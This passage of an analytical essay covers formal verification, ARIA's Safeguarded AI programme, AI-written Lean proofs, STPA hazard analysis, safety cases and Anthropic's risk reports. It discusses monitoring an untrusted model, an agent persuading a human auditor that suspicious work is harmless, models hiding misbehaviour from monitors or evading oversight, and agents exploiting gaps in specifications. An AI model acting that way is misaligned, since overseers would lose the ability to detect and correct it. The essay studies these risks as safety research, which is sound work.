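Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what might go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He gives the example of the Mars lander Perseverance, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run correctly but no proof that it would land safely.

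*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. The verifier then has to show that a plan is safe for every temperature the model allows. As it runs, the system can also check the model against sensor readings and switch to a cautious backup if the two diverge.

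This answer works well for a power grid or a chemical plant, but less well for a system that talks to people. A cautious model of human behaviour has to allow for many possible reactions to a sentence, and for almost any sentence some of those reactions are harmful, so the verifier would reject nearly everything. With a narrower model the verifier would accept more, but someone would have to justify that model with evidence about how people behave.

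The proposal's supporters also point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Writing an assumption down lets reviewers argue about it, but doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

### From gatekeepers to verified software

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, began testing these ideas in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to demonstrate useful AI with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

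The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had stopped the part that would have developed specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote in May 2026 that £18 million had gone to proof tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped the second phase, on physical systems such as supply chains, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. It had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that this hope was wrong.

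None of this refutes the original proposal, which nobody has tried on a general-purpose assistant. But the programme has moved towards conventional software, where specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

### A very large proof in 11 days

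AI agents greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs in 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy `a^n + b^n = c^n` when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians had expected that rewriting it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, would take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant for the job.

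Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed the formalization in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researcher gave them a platform that kept a shared map of how the theorems depended on each other.

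Before 2026, some proofs seemed too long for people to translate. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of an important family of mathematical structures, and its human proof takes up between 10,000 and 15,000 pages. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought it hopeless to get people to translate that proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI. After reviewing the Fermat proof, Buzzard told Anthropic that such techniques would help remove errors from published mathematics and reduce referees' work.

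Lean checks every step of the Fermat proof, so nobody has to read its 13 million lines to trust it, but people still have to make sure that the agents proved the right theorem. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that AxiomProver, Axiom Math's tool, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean before proving it, and a mistake in translation could produce a correct proof of something else. For Fermat, a separate program confirmed that the agents' statement matched the one already in Lean's main public library. That check was simple because the theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means.

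### Cheaper proofs, same specifications

Labour was the main obstacle to verifying conventional software more widely. At $350 per line, a system with a million lines would cost $350 million, even if the effort grew no faster than the code. If agents can prove things about programs as well as they now prove things about numbers, that cost could fall a great deal. The Fermat proof is only indirect evidence of this, since programs change often and few are designed with proof in mind. But agents can also build verification tools. Two researchers had Claude write the code for vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months.

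Programmers will still have to write specifications, or at least read them carefully. Suppose a company asks an agent for a refund program and a proof that it never pays a customer more than she spent. A program that refuses every refund meets this specification. The company also has to require the program to pay every valid claim, and to define "valid". Dalrymple notes that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the agent has to prove its code correct in all cases. The agent can still exploit a forgotten requirement. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs get longer.

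Proving that a model's output is correct is different from proving that the model is safe. If an agent writes a payment program and a checker accepts the proof, the program meets its specification even if the agent was careless or malicious. In a selection diagram, an S-node points into the author's mistakes, because agents and people make different ones. But given that the checker accepts the proof, whether the code meets the specification doesn't depend on who wrote it. This part of the lesson transfers completely, provided that the checker is sound and the agent cannot tamper with it.

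The same proof is no evidence about what else the agent did. While writing the payment program, it might have copied customers' records or sent a misleading email. Ruling that out by proof would require either a specification of everything the agent should avoid or surrounding software that limits its permissions.

Klein's work on seL4 suggests how to prove something about a system that contains an unverified part. He describes a device that connects a user to one of two secret networks at a time and must never leak information between them. It runs copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of unverified code. The security analysis assumes that these copies will do anything they can to subvert the device. The seL4 kernel keeps them isolated, so engineers need to trust only the kernel and about 2,000 other lines of code. An AI agent could replace one of the Linux copies, and the security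 argument would not depend on what its weights had learned.

A design like this protects only the specified property, here that no information passes between the networks. It would not stop an agent from giving its user bad advice. Still, a narrow property is worth proving for many ordinary systems. Programmers can specify that a portal must never execute text that arrives in a request, even though nobody could have proved that OpenAI's agent would leave the Medicare portal alone.

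## Hazard analysis and the written safety case

Even with a proof that an agent cannot leak data between two networks, someone still has to weigh that proof together with test results, permission limits and past incidents, and decide whether the remaining risk of deploying the agent is acceptable. In several industries, engineers must record the evidence and reasoning behind that decision in a safety case.

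Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and have since spread to oil platforms, military aircraft, cars and healthcare. Under traditional safety rules, a company must build to a set specification, such as a wall of a certain thickness. Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the company must argue that its design meets it. The usual British goal is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means a company may stop making improvements only when further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth.

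### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides one top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. Suppose the refund company wants its agent to answer customers and pay small refunds without staff approval. The top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for this job. The company has decided it can accept up to £5,000 a month in wrong payments and up to one answer in 1,000 that misstates the refund terms.

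| Claim | Evidence | Argument connecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments cost at most £5,000 a month | Review and tests of the payment code | Every payment goes through this code, which stops paying at £5,000 |
| At most one answer in 1,000 misstates the terms | 3,000 test questions without an error | The questions resemble those customers ask, and the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests |

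Engineers can check the argument about payments by reading the code. The argument about wrong answers is much harder to defend, because customers may ask new questions and the model may detect a test and behave differently. Writing out both arguments makes this difference easy to see. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case template for AI because it rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

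The smaller claims also have to cover everything that could go seriously wrong. Neither claim in the table covers the agent giving one customer's address to another. To find such omissions, engineers carry out a hazard analysis.

### Looking for more than broken parts

Failure mode and effects analysis is an older method in which engineers go through a machine part by part, working out how each part could fail and what would happen next. It suits valves and cables better than accidents like Ariane 5's, which did not begin with a broken part. Khlaaf considers the method unsuitable for AI because hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails because of its design.

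Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a matter of control, and has four stages:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Map who or what gives commands, to whom, and what feedback they get. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
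3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

Stage 3 uses the same four questions for every command. Take a manager's order to suspend the refund agent:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent goes on paying a fraudster |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | Customers with urgent claims cannot reach anyone |
| It comes at the wrong time | The manager suspends the agent after the money has gone |
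| It lasts too long or not long enough | The agent starts again before engineers have fixed the fault |

In stage 4, the analyst might find that the manager would act too late because she sees payments only in a weekly report. A daily report would easily solve this. An engineer looking for broken parts would probably have missed the problem, because no part is broken.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on a more dangerous arrangement. An AI company lets a model it does not fully trust run experiments on confidential code, while other models and a human auditor watch for leaks. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario. Mylius listed 18 hazards, followed one of them through all four stages, and found several causes that a safety case ought to address:

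- Staff notice a leak but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
- Software orders a reset of the agent's memory, the reset fails, and nothing reports the failure.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

Only the failed reset involves a defective component. The other two could happen with all the software working as designed.

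This was a demonstration on a hypothetical system. The earlier sketch was never meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Some evidence from practice comes from a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of a service and found defects. Google judged in hindsight that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though the pilot involved conventional software.

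STPA carries over to AI fairly easily because the analyst studies the commands and feedback around a system, and an AI model has these just as any program does. But STPA gives no probabilities, so an analyst can establish that an agent might persuade an auditor, but not how often it will try.

### The Nimrod safety case

Even a thorough method helps only if people use it to look for hazards. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the preceding years, but they had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe, which is probably how the fire started.

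Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Leveson similarly warned in 2011 that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She preferred that they look for ways it could be unsafe, as they do in STPA.

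One accident cannot show that safety cases are useless, since reviewers of other safety cases may have prevented accidents. But the evidence that safety cases help is also thin, and as with the standards for aircraft software, nobody has measured the benefit well. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. It had also moved offshore inspection to a different regulator, so even a sharp fall in accidents would not show which reform had worked.

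A written safety case most plausibly improves safety because a reviewer who wants to find gaps reads the argument and can act on what they find. This could also work for AI, but it depends on the reviewer's knowledge and powers, which may differ greatly from a nuclear inspector's.

### A fixed system, a bounded use and known hazards

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the practices that safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have relied on. Engineers build a system to a precise specification for a stated use, list its hazards systematically and validate it. They can then leave the safety argument largely alone until the next design change. The paper acknowledges that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change, but argues that AI changes where and when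 the uncertainty arises.

Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and sometimes only after people have used it. A hazard analysis finished before then cannot include abilities nobody expected. For example, the refund company's payment limit may be secure against the model the company tested, but not against a later model that is good at finding flaws in payment software.

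If the company rents the model from another firm, that firm may decide when the model changes. After an update, all 3,000 test results could be for a model that customers no longer use. A contract that keeps the company on one version would help until the supplier withdraws that version. The company's own changes to prompts, documents and tools can also make the test results out of date.

Evaluators often lack a reliable standard of correct behaviour, so they argue instead that a model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody may have checked whether those were safe. Equal error rates can also hide different harms. If staff and the model both get 2% of answers wrong, the staff's mistakes may be scattered, while the model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a particular question.

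Lee and colleagues recommend updating the safety case continually, with claims linked to measurements from the system in use. Software could flag the claim about payments for review whenever the monthly total approached £5,000, or the claim about wrong answers whenever the supplier changed the model. This works for hazards that someone has already written a claim about. The recommendation draws on a review of 112 studies, which is good evidence of what researchers have proposed but not of whether the proposals prevent harm.

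### Setting a tolerable failure rate

Engineers in older industries often calculate how reliable a safeguard has to be. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats ten times a year, and its owner will accept one explosion in 1,000 years. The emergency valve may then fail at most once in 10,000 uses:

`(1 / 1,000) / 10 = 1 / 10,000`

Standards group such targets into "safety integrity levels" and require more rigorous development methods at the higher levels.

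Khlaaf argues that AI developers have made too little use of software safety methods and have borrowed from hardware engineering and computer security instead. She wants them to adopt the distinction software safety makes between a system doing what its designers intended and being safe. For example, a self-driving car may be required to reach the correct lane before a turn, and a separate safety requirement would forbid it from forcing other drivers to brake sharply on the way. An AI model that did exactly what its developers wanted would still need separate safety requirements.

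But she doesn't think developers can set risk tolerances and failure rates as the reactor's owner does. They cannot yet estimate how often a model will cause a particular harm, and many techniques that give engineers confidence in critical software do not work on model weights. Like Pan and colleagues, she would first define the system's intended use precisely, an idea she takes from self-driving cars. She would assess a general-purpose model separately for each application, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

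Risks of human extinction make the calculation harder still. Feakins and colleagues note that if such a loss counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and they suggest the ALARP principle as a solution. This does not seem to work, because no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. A developer would still have to state what probability it accepts and show that the true probability is lower.

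### A borrowed form

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers justify safety cases for advanced AI by pointing to their use in other industries, but have left out much of what those industries do. In most AI safety cases, a developer tests a finished model, finds nothing too dangerous and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. Its safety case begins with the design and continues until the engine leaves service.

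For a language model, a safety case begun early in development would record why developers chose certain training data, whether they removed dangerous material, and whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. If safety cases helped mainly by making people consider hazards this early, copying only the final document will not provide the same benefit.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's honesty, as an engineer can calculate how a blade's thickness affects its strength. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine, and developers have to rely more on tests, despite their limits. Feakins and colleagues offer an example of a better argument, but they support it with published research rather than evidence about a particular model.

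Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection to safety cases. He thinks they make people reason worse and that companies should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They are right about good practice, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that Greenblatt's worry can come true even in an industry with decades of experience.

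### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments of this kind. It said in 2025 that it chose the title "risk report" because it was not yet arguing that it had achieved a risk level set in advance. These documents therefore lack the fixed target that a traditional safety case has to meet, which fits Khlaaf's view that nobody knows how to set such a target.

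Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concludes that the risk of sabotage is "very low". It supports this with evidence from earlier models, the incentives that training creates, the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model, and an assessment before release. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6, lists four general claims behind it. One is that any model Anthropic trains with its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own.

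This claim rests partly on an assumption from conventional engineering, that a process which has produced acceptable systems will produce another. Littlewood and Strigini showed that past successes give only limited confidence in the next program. Past successes give even less confidence when developers build each new model to be more capable than the last. Anthropic also assesses each model separately, so the conclusion does not have to rest on past models alone.

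Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's August argument depends heavily on the claim that models probably cannot evade the company's oversight. If that is true, finding no sign of severe hidden misalignment is good evidence that there is none.

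To see how much depends on this step, suppose the company initially estimates a 5% probability that a model is severely misaligned, then searches for signs of misalignment and finds none.

| Chance that the search would expose such a model | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

Engineers can usually assume that the equipment they monitor, such as a boiler, will not learn to distort its gauge readings, but a model might learn to hide misbehaviour from its monitors. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models and found their behaviour easy to detect. This is useful evidence about how well searches for misbehaviour work, although misalignment that arises by accident could be subtler.

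Outside review has found gaps in these arguments. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risks of AI automating research. METR doubted that the kind of survey answers Anthropic had used were reliable. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second version of its review to account for the planned changes.

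This is how a safety case is supposed to improve, but the reviewers' findings applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had already published a separate assessment of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April. In it, the company admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

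Reviewers also need to know whether the safeguards in an argument are operating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure from August, that the filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A safety case that counts such filters as a safeguard has to include evidence that they are on and show which users they cover. That evidence is easy to collect because the setting is in the software around the model.

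### What an auditor can check

Outside scrutiny may soon become more common. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

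The accord, as reported, is built around controls and audits, not safety cases. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls by comparing its rules with its records, and would probably notice a filter that had been off for eleven months. A company could still pass this check with a filter that always runs but misses most dangerous requests. To judge whether the controls are sufficient, the auditor also needs an argument that they keep risk to an acceptable level.

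Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Nimrod case shows why the question matters. The Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the safety case without having read the reports behind it. An auditor's powers also matter. A nuclear regulator that finds a serious gap can keep a reactor shut, whereas under a voluntary accord the AI companies decide what to do about an auditor's findings.
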